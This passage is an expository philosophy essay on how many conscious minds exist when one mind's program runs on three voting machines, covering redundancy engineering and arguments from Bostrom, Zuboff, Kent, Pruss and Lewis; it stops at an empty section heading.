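# How many conscious minds are there when one mind is executed three times and the majority output is used?

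## The case of three executions and a voter, and the possible answers

Many philosophers of mind think that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Computers can fail, so engineers who cannot tolerate a failure sometimes run one program on three machines at once. A device called a voter compares the three results and passes on whichever result at least two of the machines share. If a mind's program were run this way, it would not be obvious whether the system contained one conscious subject or three. Anyone talking to the system would receive a single reply, but each machine would do all of the processing that the mind requires. Some ways of counting give other numbers, including seven.

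The question is how many conscious subjects there are, where a conscious subject is a bundle of experiences had together. If someone tastes coffee while hearing rain, both experiences belong to one bundle, and a neighbour's experience of the same rain belongs to a different one. An execution is one complete run of the mind's program on one machine. The three executions, A, B and C, start from the same state and receive the same inputs, so they run in lockstep, going through the same states at the same steps, as long as no part fails.

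Talking to the system would not settle how many minds it contains. Each machine runs the same program on the same inputs, so the system would give the same answers with one machine as with three, even to that question. The available evidence therefore consists of arguments.

### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give dependable results when each of its parts sometimes fails. His basic remedy was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produce.

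Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credited the idea to von Neumann and worked out what it gains. Let R be the probability that one machine works, and assume that the machines fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system gives the right result if all three machines work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two of them work, which has probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three may be the faulty one. The sum is

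R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.9 this comes to 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Voting doesn't improve reliability at R = 0.5, and it lowers reliability when R is below 0.5. For example, three machines with R = 0.4 make a system that works only about 35 per cent of the time.

Von Neumann's formula allows for a faulty voter. If each machine errs with probability η and the voter with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). A voter that errs once in a hundred times would raise the error rate in the example from 2.8 per cent to about 3.7 per cent.

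Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that reliability depends on how much of the machine sits between one vote and the next. In their example, a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a reliability of about 0.37. Triplicating the whole computer lowers this to about 0.31, by the formula. But if the designer divides the computer into 60 modules, triplicates each module and puts a vote after each, the reliability rises to 0.95. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to hold votes during the process and not only at the end, so the scenario of the three executions has different versions, depending on where the votes take place.

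### Three places for the vote

A two-bit counter is a program small enough to make the versions easy to compare. It stores a number from 0 to 3. At each step it adds an input of 0 or 1 to that number, with 3 + 1 giving 0, and its output is the number it holds. Nobody supposes a counter is conscious, but it has the same general form as a program that would simulate a brain. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, describe such a simulation as a large memory that holds the brain's present state and a program that computes the next state from the present one and the sensory input. Leaving the input aside, they write this as xₙ = f(xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the state at step n and f is the rule the program applies.

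Suppose all three executions of the counter start at 0 and receive the input 1 four times. At step 2, a stray particle flips a bit in B's memory, so B holds 3 instead of 2.

| Step | A and C | B, with a vote on the final output only | B, with a vote at every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3, then reset to 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the voter compares only the final outputs, it receives 0, 1 and 0 at step 4 and passes on 0. B stays one ahead of the others for as long as it runs, and the voter does not affect any of the executions. Sklaroff, describing the Space Shuttle's computers in an IBM research journal, noted that comparing outputs at the computer's normal interface avoids the special circuits needed for a comparison inside the machine.

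Another design divides time into short frames, takes a vote at the end of each, and feeds the result back to all three machines as part of their next input. B is then wrong for only one frame. An anonymous commenter under mako yass's post *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (2021) described flight-control computers that work this way. Each computer receives the last voted output along with the sensor readings, so a machine that has just made a temporary error can still contribute to the next frame. This method works better for the counter than it would for a mind. The counter's output is its entire state, so the voted number repairs B completely. A mind's output is speech and movement, which leave out most of its state, so the voted result would also have to include the mind's memory to repair a corrupted one.

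The vote can also take place at every component and every step. The counter needs one circuit for each bit. The low bit flips whenever the input is 1, and the high bit flips when the input is 1 and the low bit was already 1. If the designer triplicates both circuits and sends every bit through a vote before any other circuit reads it, B's stray bit does not spread. The system also tolerates some double faults. Suppose the right number is 2 (binary 10), but a fault in A's low bit gives 3 (binary 11) and a fault in B's high bit gives 0 (binary 00). A voter that compares whole numbers receives 3, 0 and 2 and finds no majority. Voters that compare the bits separately receive two 1s in the high place and two 0s in the low place, so they recover 2.

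Von Neumann used triplication at every level to prove that a designer can keep errors under control, but he called the method impractical because the number of components roughly triples with each added level of depth. Lyons and Vanderkulk found the hardware requirements more manageable. The most reliable design makes each module about as large as the voting circuitry that feeds it and takes about six times the hardware of a single computer. With far fewer votes, a little over three times the hardware is enough to reach a reliability of 0.95 in their example. This design complicates the counting of minds because A's high-bit circuit always works with a low bit that all three machines helped to determine, so the three runs are no longer independent.

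### Running a program, and two senses of "same"

The puzzle arises only if a program can have experiences. The usual basis for assuming this is functionalism, the view that a mind is whatever has the right pattern of states, inputs, outputs and transitions, whether it is made of nerve cells, silicon or anything else. The standard doubt, which Mogensen illustrates in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* with an example from the philosopher John Searle, is that beer cans and string could also have the right pattern, and it is hard to believe that they would be conscious. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, makes a weaker assumption that is enough for the counting problem. He supposes only that a sufficiently powerful digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, and leaves open whether this is necessarily true.

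A program is abstract, and a physical system implements it when the system's states and causal links mirror those of the program. For the counter, four physical states of the memory, such as four patterns of voltage, correspond to the numbers 0 to 3, and the circuits produce each pattern from the previous one according to the rule. The causal requirement excludes a strip of film with the pictures 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, which matches the run in the table but would have shown the same pictures if every input had been 0.

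How much causal structure a system needs to implement a program is disputed. Schneider and Olum illustrate the problem with a "slave computer", which has the same memory as an ordinary computer running a simulated brain but copies each state from that computer and computes nothing. It seems not to think, since its states do not cause one another. They then imagine a machine that copies each state and then also computes it, storing the result in memory cells that already contain exactly that data. The computation is now the direct cause of the state, yet it seems to make no difference, and they conclude that the distinction between copying and thinking is weaker than it first appeared. The simplest version of the three-execution case avoids this difficulty. When the vote is taken only on the final output, each machine computes its own states and would have responded correctly to other inputs,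 so A, B and C each implement the program on any account that lets ordinary computers run programs.

These three implementations may or may not be three minds, because "the same" has two meanings. Two people who read the same newspaper may have two copies that are exactly alike, or they may share one. Philosophers call the first relation qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. The machines are clearly three separate objects in exactly similar states, but Bostrom asks whether the experiences are separate too. Duplication, as he defines it, is the thesis that two brains in the same conscious state have two numerically distinct experiences, and Unification is the thesis that they share one. He treats this question separately from personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

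Leibniz's law does not settle the question, though a commenter under mako yass's post tried to use it, objecting that separate things cannot be indistinguishable. A, B and C differ in location and in the matter that composes them, so the law does not imply that they are one machine. The two theses dispute whether the experiences also differ in some respect, or inherit a difference from the machines.

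### Where the case comes from

Bostrom came close to the voting case in 2006. He imagined identical programs, each simulating a mind and its surroundings, running in lockstep on two computers, and asked at what point one computer becomes two if someone slowly splits it down the middle. His computers have no voter. Schneider and Olum added the motive of reliability in 2013. They consider a computer that carries out every computation twice, as machines from Tandem Computers did, and ask whether it contains two observers. They are interested in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's place among all the observers one might be, and they find it odd that such reasoning should depend on how an engineer chose to build a computer. Their computer cannot take a majority vote either, because with only two results a disagreement reveals an error but neither result can outvote the other.

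The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the voting case in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk at an IBM research centre. He supposes that a computer simulating a brain runs the code three times, purely to correct errors, and takes the majority vote of the outcomes. He asks whether this would create three copies of the consciousness, and whether it would matter if the copies ran on different planets or in different centuries. He also asks whether the redundancy inside an ordinary brain might already be producing several copies of its owner. Aaronson says that Olum, who spoke at the same workshop the day before, covered much of this ground. It is unclear whether anyone put the voting case in print earlier.

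In December 2021, mako yass described a similar case on the forum LessWrong, in a post about the probability of being one brain and not another. The case involved three redundant brains wired to the same body, and when readers asked what that meant, mako yass pointed to triple modular redundancy. The related question about a pair is still being discussed. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a paper on Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a predictor has filled), asks whether a person and a simulated duplicate are one conscious being, and whether a barely perceptible difference in some colours would make them two. The higher counts have no comparable history. Aaronson asks about three copies, and Schneider and Olum ask about two observers. "Subset-counting problem" is a fair description of how one reaches seven, but it is not an established name.

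### The candidate answers

*None.* Anyone who thinks that a program cannot be conscious will give this answer. Aaronson mentions two such views. Searle holds that consciousness needs the causal powers of biology, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that it depends on quantum-gravitational effects in the brain's microtubules. Aaronson says that neither view ever struck him as much of an improvement. He suggests a third possibility, without claiming that it is correct, in which a conscious system must constantly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records in a way that nobody could copy exactly. Ordinary computers are easy to copy, so on this proposal the three machines would probably contain no mind. *Killing Science Fiction* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that conscious states cannot be copied or repeated. Since program states can be, it would follow that a conscious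 state is never merely a state of a program.

The answer may be *one*, because the system has one output and, from the user's side, one personality, and the extra machines are there only to catch faults. Schneider and Olum express the attraction of this answer well in their remark about the engineer, although they reject it. Two different beliefs lead to it. A supporter of Unification thinks that A, B and C have a single experience because their states are exactly alike, and would say so even if they were on three planets with no voter connecting them. Someone else may think that the mind belongs to the voted system as a whole, with the executions as its parts, and so would not count three unconnected machines as one mind.

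One possible answer is *three*. If we switch off B and C and bypass the voter, we are left with an ordinary computer, A, running a mind. It is hard to see why A would stop having a mind when we switch the others back on, or why B and C would lack one. Bostrom accepts Duplication, which gives three minds when the executions are independent, and Schneider and Olum also favor counting duplicates separately.

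One possible answer is four. The voter needs two matching results, so no single execution can determine the output, but any two can, and so can all three together. If a mind has to be something that controls what the body says and does, the candidates are the four majorities: A and B, A and C, B and C, and all three.

The answer could be *seven* if we drop the demand for control, because every group of executions then becomes a candidate for a conscious mind: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. On this view, a pair running in lockstep, taken as one large machine, also goes through all the states of the program, so it implements the program as much as either member does.

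The last two counts grow quickly with the number of executions. Each of n executions is either in a given group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ groups, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty group. When n is odd, either a group or its complement is a majority, but not both, so half of all the groups, or 2ⁿ⁻¹, are majorities.

| What one counts | Formula | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single executions | n | 3 | 5 |
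| Majorities (n odd) | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 |
| All nonempty groups | 2ⁿ − 1 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 31 |

An engineer who increased the number of machines from three to five, so that the system could survive a second fault, would add two minds on one way of counting and twenty-four on another.

One possible answer is that the number is not whole. Machines can be partly separate, for instance when the insulation between two halves of a circuit blocks signals only some of the time. If full separation gives two experiences and no separation gives one, a sudden jump at some particular thickness of insulation seems arbitrary. Bostrom therefore takes seriously the idea that such a system might have 1.78 experiences of the same kind, and that a single computer with unreliable parts might have 0.85 of one. He also considers the possibility that there is no fact about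 whether the number is one or two. Even then, he thinks, fractions could make the concept of a number of experiences more precise for such cases.

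## One experience or three: whether identical executions share a mind

Suppose that A, B and C run without a fault while the simulated mind drinks a cup of coffee, and that the voter compares only their final outputs. Each machine goes through the states that produce the experience of tasting coffee. According to Duplication, there are three such experiences, exactly alike, one for each machine. According to Unification, there is only one, and there would still be one if an engineer switched off B and C halfway through the cup.

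Bostrom assumes that experience supervenes on the physical, which means experiences cannot differ unless something physical differs too. The three machines must therefore produce the same kind of experience, but the assumption does not determine how many experiences there are. Each machine that goes through the right states could have its own experience, or there could be a single experience for the pattern of states, with the extra machines being spare copies of its physical basis.

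His question is about experiences, not persons, but the number of experiences determines the number of conscious subjects. If nothing joins the three tastes, they belong to three bundles, even if the mind's friends would call it one person.

A physicalist might reply that the two sides agree about everything the machines do and disagree only about words. Bostrom thinks the theses differ in what they imply about how we should act and what we can learn from observation, and he suggests these implications may be part of what the theses mean. Most of his case for Duplication starts from these implications.

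### Bostrom's case for Duplication

If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so a person who cared only about pleasure and pain would have no reason to object. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, since torture is no less wrong when an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. Unification also implies that an engineer who switched on executions B and C while A was in agony would do no harm.

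A supporter of Unification can still condemn the torturer, who presumably has cruel intentions and cannot know that an exact copy exists. That explains why we would blame the torturer, but not why the victim's pain seems to matter regardless of what happens elsewhere. Still, I don't think the argument against Unification is conclusive, because it assumes that a second instance of the same pain makes the world worse, and some people who count two instances reject that assumption.

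Bostrom's next argument against Unification draws on cosmology. On the standard Big Bang model with the simplest topology, space is infinite if it is flat or open, and the data available to him suggested that it is. Random processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any particular state, so an infinite universe will almost certainly contain every possible human brain state, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause a pain or a pleasure, because every such experience already exists. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are.

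Duplication implies that each of us can cause experiences, but that doesn't solve the problem for every kind of ethics. If infinitely many copies of a pain already exist, adding one leaves the number infinite, so someone who judges acts by the total amount of pain in the universe has a problem whichever thesis is true. The argument works best for people who care about the particular pain that an act causes.

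The same infinite universe creates a problem about evidence. Bostrom's example is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. If every possible observation occurs somewhere, somebody would read 2.7 on a faulty instrument even if the true value were 3.1, so the fact that somebody has read 2.7 is not evidence that the value is 2.7. The frequency of each reading is still evidence, because nearly everyone who measures the temperature will read the true value.

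Suppose that 999 readings in 1,000 are correct, and that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people taking readings. With Duplication, a reading of 2.7 has probability 0.999 if the true temperature is 2.7 and 0.001 if it is 3.1, so it favours 2.7 by 999 to 1. With Unification, each fully detailed experience exists only once. There are presumably as many detailed ways of reading 2.7 as of reading 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 has probability one half whichever temperature is true, and it favours neither. Even if there were more ways of reading 2.7, the reading would still favour neither, because there would be more of them whatever the true temperature was.

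A supporter of Unification could give the single experience a weight proportional to the number of brains that have it, which would restore the odds of 999 to 1. Bostrom expects repairs of this kind to be less natural than counting the experiences. I think they also make the disagreement smaller than it looked. For A, B and C, the repair gives one experience with a weight of three. If this weight also matters in ethics, it is hard to say how this differs from three experiences with a weight of one each.

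Bostrom also appeals to intuition. If Unification is true, he writes, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that has already occurred in a distant galaxy. It would be odd for your experience to depend on brains that have no causal connection with yours.

This argument seems to me weaker than the others, because a supporter of Unification can say instead that your brain continues to have the experience after 10:34, as the distant brain did, and that the distant brain affects only whether yours adds a new experience to the world. Similarly, the thousandth printed copy of a novel contains the whole story but doesn't add a new novel to the world. That dependence may still seem strange, but it is much less alarming than the idea that events in another galaxy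 could end somebody's consciousness.

### Exchanging the parts of two brains

Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion on the question in the literature, Arnold Zuboff's, which favoured Unification. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) describes a thought experiment in which your brain and an exact duplicate lie at opposite ends of an operating table, and electrodes feed both the same stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the activity in both brains is unaffected. It seems that you stay where you are. The scientist then swaps the other three quarters one at a time, and at each step there is as little reason as before to say that you have moved.

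But all the matter that was on the left is now on the right, and vice versa. If the scientist had swapped the two brains whole, we would have said that you had moved to the other end. The two procedures have the same result and differ only in their history. Zuboff found it implausible that history alone could determine which end you were at. He concluded that there had only ever been one subject and one experience, present equally at both ends of the table.

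The experiment is easier to picture with computers. An engineer could swap the circuit boards of A and B one at a time between two steps of the program, and neither run's computation would change.

Bostrom replies that the story is no problem for Duplication. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, so there are two streams throughout. This is true whether we say the brains swapped places or stayed put and exchanged their matter. Bostrom seems right about the count. Zuboff raises a real puzzle about which stream is yours at the end, but you can be unsure which of two streams is yours without doubting that there are two. Zuboff's argument requires the stronger claim that a subject's identity can never depend on history, which someone who accepts Duplication can deny.

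Zuboff also offers a comparison that makes Unification easier to understand. Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in a bookshop contain one novel and one character called Huckleberry Finn. Swapping the first halves of the two copies changes the copies but not the novel. He proposes that an experience is like the novel and a brain is like a copy. The novel survives the destruction of one copy as long as another exists, and this gave him, when he was anxious about death, some hope of surviving in a large enough universe. The comparison shows that some things can be counted by pattern, but it doesn't show that pains can, and Bostrom's example of the copied brain counts against that view.

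Zuboff later added a statistical argument. If you found a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, you should infer that they were double-headed, because this result is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely with double-headed coins than with fair ones. On the ordinary view of persons, you exist only because a specific parcel of matter happened to take on a specific form, which was enormously unlikely. If the parcel of matter makes no difference to who you are, your existence required much less luck, so Zuboff concludes that this view is far more probable. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism* cites a 2024 work in which he still defends the inference as the reasoning behind all empirical discovery.

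The inference depends on treating "I exist" as a surprising fact beyond the fact that some people exist. On the ordinary view it is much less surprising, because whoever had been born could have said the same. The argument is also a problem for anybody who wants to support only Unification, because it implies more than that. Zuboff points out that the particular form was as unlikely as the particular matter, so the same reasoning implies that your existence did not require that form either. He accepts this and concludes that all conscious beings are one person. He therefore counts A, B and C as one subject, but that subject also includes the engineer and everybody else.

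### Functionalism and the identity of indiscernibles

A more modest argument for Unification starts from functionalism, and Kent (2019) sets it out in *Replication Ethics* without endorsing it. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then facts about the hardware, including the number of machines, should not affect the nature of the experience. Kent adds that it is hard to draw a general line between one run and several, since we could describe a single computer as several by imagining each of its wires divided.

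If identical runs on machines in different places can share one experience, Kent sees no compelling reason why runs at different times could not. The answer to Aaronson's question about copies in different centuries would then also be "one". Relativity makes it awkward to say that only simultaneous runs share their experiences. "Simultaneous" would have to become "too far apart for a signal to pass between them", and the shared experience would split or recombine as the machines moved in or out of reach of each other's signals.

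I think the argument has a gap in its use of the word "nature". A functionalist should agree that the coffee tastes the same however many machines there are, but it doesn't follow that the number of experiences stays the same. Functionalism is a theory of which systems have minds, and two systems can satisfy the same functional description.

A supporter of Unification could fill the gap with the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things share all their properties. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, considers this move because it would block his main argument, which concerns composite minds made up of two duplicates. Since the machines differ in position, the principle has to be that two minds cannot have the same history of thought, or the same history of functional states.

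Pruss finds this implausible. Some philosophers regard two immaterial minds thinking exactly the same thoughts as a standard counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles. Even if that principle were true, it would not be enough, because A and B need only have the same functional organisation and could differ in physical details that do not affect the program.

He also doubts that two duplicates always have the same thoughts. Suppose one lives among lakes of water and the other among lakes of a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. When each thinks "There is water here", they may be thinking about different substances, and they certainly mean different places by "here". If they were one mind, it is unclear where that mind's "here" would be. It would also be strange if making a distant duplicate of somebody left that person without a definite location.

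This is a good objection for duplicates on separate planets, but it is much weaker when a voter is present. A, B and C get their inputs from the same sensors and control the same body, so when each runs through the thought "There is water here", all three thoughts plausibly concern the same water and the body's location. The objection could still apply if experience depended on the hardware and one of the three machines came from a different manufacturer. The machines would then not be in the same conscious state, and Unification would not apply to them.

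### Separate lives that add no value

Bostrom, in his argument about pain, infers the moral importance of experiences from their number. Kent describes a position that separates the two. In his thought experiment, a 21-year-old woman called Alice is about to die of a disease that has spared her brain. We can scan her brain and let her live out a simulated life on a computer cut off from the rest of the world. The simulation is deterministic, so every run is the same. We could run Alice's life N times, on several computers at once or one run after another, or we could give one life each to N different people whose lives would be equally good.

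If each life has value V and values add up, both plans are worth NV, and we should run Alice's life N times, since scanning one person is cheaper than scanning N. Kent names two intuitions against this. "Replication inferiority" is the intuition that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than the lives of N different people. "Replication futility" is the stronger intuition that N runs are worth no more than one.

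Kent notes that a person could accept replication futility while believing that the runs are distinct lives. Alice's experiences might occur N times, in different places or at different times, without the repetitions adding any value. Someone with this view could count three minds in the voting case and deny that the second and third have any value of their own. Unification also supports replication futility, because it implies that there is only one life to value.

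His reasons are mostly intuitions. It seems to him less good to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He would be happy if somebody promised him an extra year of simulated life, but not much more grateful to hear that the same year would also run on other computers. He admits that the usual explanation of diminishing value does not apply here. An eleventh orange is worth less to us because we have grown tired of oranges, but we never meet the Alices, and no Alice remembers another.

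All of this concerns lives worth living. It is harder to believe that a billion runs of the same torture would be no worse than one. A defender of replication futility has to accept this or explain why pleasure and pain differ. Still, Kent has shown that one can deny that a copy adds value without denying that it has an experience. This weakens Bostrom's first argument as a proof of Duplication, unless Bostrom is right to suggest that the moral difference is part of what Duplication means.

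### When the voter rejects one result

Kent then imagines small glitches, such as a patch in Alice's visual field having a slightly wrong shade for a moment in one run, with no later effects. He argues that such a small change can hardly alter the value of the runs, so if identical copies add no value, nearly identical ones add very little. Value can change gradually in this way, but under Unification the smallest noticeable difference in shade turns one experience into two, because experiences count as one only if they are exactly alike.

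Any fault in a voting system raises this difficulty. Suppose the simulated mind is looking at a green lamp when a stray particle disturbs B, so that B experiences a red lamp. The voter receives "green" from A and C and "red" from B, and outputs "green".

If Duplication is true, there were three experiences before the fault and there are still three after it, one with different content. If nobody corrects B, it becomes a mind that hears its body say "green" when it meant to say "red", and it may never influence the body again. If the system overwrites B with the majority state, B goes back to seeing green and has no memory of the red lamp. We might say that B's subject survived with a brief gap in its memory, or that one subject ended and another began, but either way there are three experiences at each step.

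On Unification, there is one experience before the fault and two during it, because A and C still share theirs. If B continues with its own memories and reactions, the number stays at two. If the majority state overwrites B, the number returns to one, and this routine repair ends a subject that a stray particle created, possibly only a fraction of a second earlier. The two theses give the same number only when all three executions have different experiences, and in that case the voter may have no majority to output.

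When a second experience begins also depends on what the fault affects. Unification concerns conscious states, so a damaged memory would not separate B from the others until it affected B's experience, for example when B recalled it. A system that compared memories at the end of every frame could repair the damage before a second experience began, whereas one that voted only on speech would not detect it until B said something different.

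Bostrom's discussion of unreliable parts complicates both counts. He models a faulty part as a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables. If some disabled parts happen to give the right outputs anyway, he judges that the computer has only mimicked the program on that run, because those parts were not working. So B's results might match the others even though B was not really running the program, and the voter could not detect this. One disabled circuit among billions presumably makes very little difference. Once the fault ends, B is a normal execution again, just as the faulty counter went on adding correctly from the wrong number.

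### Pruss's divergence argument

Pruss uses the possibility of such differences to argue that identical executions never share a mind in the first place. His premise is that the number of minds at present does not depend on what will happen to them later. Suppose that A and B would be one mind if they agreed for ever. By the premise, they are then one mind today even if they are going to disagree tomorrow. But A tomorrow is the same mind as A today, and B tomorrow is the same mind as B today. If we write A₁ and B₁ for the minds today and A₂ and B₂ for the minds tomorrow, we have

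A₂ = A₁, A₁ = B₁ and B₁ = B₂, so A₂ = B₂.

This is absurd if A sees a green lamp tomorrow and B sees a red one. So A and B were not one mind today, and by the premise they would not have been one mind even if they had never differed.

The argument requires only that the machines could disagree, and voting would be pointless if they could not. Overwriting B afterwards makes no difference, because a single step at which A and B have different experiences is enough.

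Pruss's argument depends on counting things that last from one day to the next. An experience of a green lamp at noon is not identical to any experience at one minute past, so the equations A₂ = A₁ and B₁ = B₂ are false for experiences. Someone who counts momentary experiences can therefore say that A and B share one at noon and have two at one minute past, and still agree with Pruss that the number at noon does not depend on the future. Since Unification is a thesis about experiences, the argument does not refute it, although its supporters have to give up the idea that a mind is a single thing that stays the same through time.

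*All the World's a Stage* (Sider, 1996) makes this idea easier to accept. Sider argues that a person is a momentary stage, and that "Ted was once a boy" is true because Ted has a suitable relation, such as psychological continuity, to an earlier stage that was a boy. In his example, a man divides into two people, Fred and Ed. Before the division, the man can truly say "I will be Fred, and I will be Ed", because he has the right relation to a later stage of each. He cannot truly say "I will be both Fred and Ed", because that would require one later stage to be both of them. Similarly, if A and B shared a mind at noon, that mind could truly say "I will see green, and I will see red", but not "I will see the lamp as both green and red".

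David Lewis gave a different solution in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He held that a person is a series of stages, and that two persons can share stages. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares such persons to roads that share a stretch and then fork. If somebody is going to divide, there are two persons all along, and they share every stage until the division. Combined with Unification, this would mean that two minds shared the experience of the green lamp until B went wrong. Lewis would reject Pruss's premise, because he thinks the number of persons present today does depend on whether a division is coming. He softens this by letting us count persons who share their present stage as one for everyday purposes, just as we would tell a pedestrian that there is one road to cross where two named roads run together.

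Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a case very close to an overwritten execution. Two persons share their stages until they divide, after which one soon dies and the other lives for many years. The shared stage does the thinking for both, so before the division neither can want to survive at the other's expense. They can want only that at least one of them survives, or that both do. Lewis thinks the weaker wish is what ordinarily matters in survival, and it comes true for both. By this standard, the mind that saw red for one step before the voter corrected it got what it had wanted beforehand, provided it shared its earlier stages with a mind that went on.

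Sider finds it preposterous that two persons could be in one place before a division. He asks why two 150-pound persons would not weigh 300 pounds together. He acknowledges that Lewis can answer that they overlap, but he also objects that counting two persons as one for everyday purposes is not really counting. Both solutions depend on four-dimensionalism, the view that things have temporal parts as well as spatial ones. Merricks observes in *Fission and Personal Identity over Time* that philosophers who think a person is wholly present at each moment have no similar defence. For them, Pruss's argument remains a serious reason to say "three".

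Neither solution supports Unification by itself. In the cases Lewis and Sider discuss, one body exists before the division, so it is natural to count one stage. Lewis describes a person-stage as a physical object with a size, a shape and a location. A, B and C are three physical objects from the beginning, so on that description they have three stages at every step. To say that they share one, we would have to identify a stage by its experience and ignore the matter that produces it, and we would have no reason to do that unless we already accepted Unification.

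## Counting every subset: the argument for seven minds

Three executions make up seven physical systems: each execution alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Anyone who answers "three" assumes that only the single executions can have minds. If the composites can too, the count rises to seven. The argument that they can comes from Pruss, who finds the extra minds absurd and uses them to attack functionalism.

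### A third mind from two duplicates

Pruss starts from a precise version of functionalism. A functional system consists of boxes connected by channels that carry signals. Each box has a set of possible states and a rule that determines its outputs and next state from its inputs and present state. What is inside a box doesn't matter. Every box also has a broken state, and a system counts as dead once any box has broken. Two systems are isomorphic if we can match their boxes, channels, signals and states one to one, so that the rules and connections correspond and broken states match broken states.

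On this version of functionalism, any system isomorphic to a mind is a mind. If a system's history (the full record of its states, inputs and outputs) matches that of a consciously thinking mind, the system is consciously thinking too.

Suppose the universe contains only one mind, A, and somebody makes a duplicate, A*, so far away that neither affects how the other works. Most of us would say there are now exactly two minds. Functionalism implies that there are at least two, because A* is isomorphic to A.

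We can treat each box b in A and its twin b* in A* as a single box, b**. Under this "unanimity encoding", b** is in state s** when both b and b* are in state s, and it is broken when their states differ. The paired boxes make up a third system, A**, whose signals are likewise pairs of matching signals from A and A*.

A** has one box for each box of A. Whenever b goes from state s to state t, its twin does the same, so the pair goes from s** to t**. The history of A** therefore matches the history of A, and functionalism implies that A** is a mind with conscious thoughts. It can't be identical to A or A*, because it has both as parts. Pruss concludes that if functionalism is true, duplicating a mind triples the number of minds. He thinks the same problem arises for philosophers who hold that a mind can exist only within a society, since we could duplicate the society and pair up its members.

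### From three minds to seven

Pruss discusses two duplicates and never mentions seven minds. The extension to three executions is derived from his argument, and the two-bit counter shows how it works.

The counter's rule is f(x, i) = x + i, with 4 wrapping round to 0, where x is the current number and i is the input. We say that a group of executions holds x when every member holds x. If a group holds x and every member receives i, each member moves to f(x, i), so the group does too. Every group therefore obeys the counter's rule for every number and input. The same reasoning would work if f were the rule of a program that simulates a brain, provided the same state and input always lead to the same next state.

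The reasoning applies to all seven groups, from the single executions to ABC. For example, AB holds 2 when A's and B's memories both hold 2. AB uses four physical bits to store what A stores in two.

Unlike the strip of film, AB also responds to its inputs. If the inputs had been 0, both machines would have stayed at 0, and so would the pair.

The argument depends on Duplication as well as functionalism. All seven groups are in the same conscious state when the simulated mind tastes its coffee, so someone who accepts Unification can agree that seven systems run the program and still count only one experience.

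### What a fault does to the composites

Suppose again that a stray particle puts B one ahead at step 2 and that the voter compares only the final outputs. The unanimity encoding then makes a composite very fragile. The majority encoding, on which ABC holds x when at least two of its members do, gives a different result.

| Step | A, C and AC | B | AB and BC | ABC, unanimity | ABC, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
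| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | broken | broken | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | broken | broken | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | broken | broken | 0 |

Under the unanimity encoding, one flipped bit in B eliminates AB, BC and ABC, leaving four candidates. Under the majority encoding, ABC also survives, leaving five. If two machines hold x and receive i, they both move to f(x, i) whatever the third does, so ABC keeps running correctly as long as A and C do. The majority encoding doesn't save AB or BC, because a majority of two machines requires both.

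The majority encoding fits the engineer's purpose better, since the third machine is there to let the system survive a fault. It also works without a voter, because A and C would still agree even if nobody compared them.

This is not true if we take the majority separately for each bit. In the earlier double fault, C holds the right number, 2 (binary 10), but A holds 3 (11) and B holds 0 (00). The bit-by-bit majority is still 2. If no voter corrects the machines, the next input, 1, moves A to 0 (00), B to 1 (01) and C to 3 (11). The bit-by-bit majority is now 1 (01), but the counter should be at 3. After such a double fault, the composite follows the program only if real voters feed the corrected bits back into the machines.

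Repairs are a problem for the unanimity encoding. If the voter resets B to the right number, the three machines return to the exact state they would have been in without the fault. By Pruss's convention, though, AB, BC and ABC stay dead, because each has had a broken box. We could define three new composites whose lives begin after the repair, and a functionalist would have to count them as minds. A fault lasting a fraction of a second would then have ended three minds and led to three new ones, even though no mind except possibly B would have a gap in its memory.

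The two encodings also make it unclear whether ABC is one candidate or two. Both give it the same history until a fault occurs. If candidates are physical systems, ABC is one system with two descriptions, and the total is seven. If each description counts as a separate candidate, the total is already eight. Pruss distinguishes A** from A by its parts, which favours seven.

### Objections to the composite

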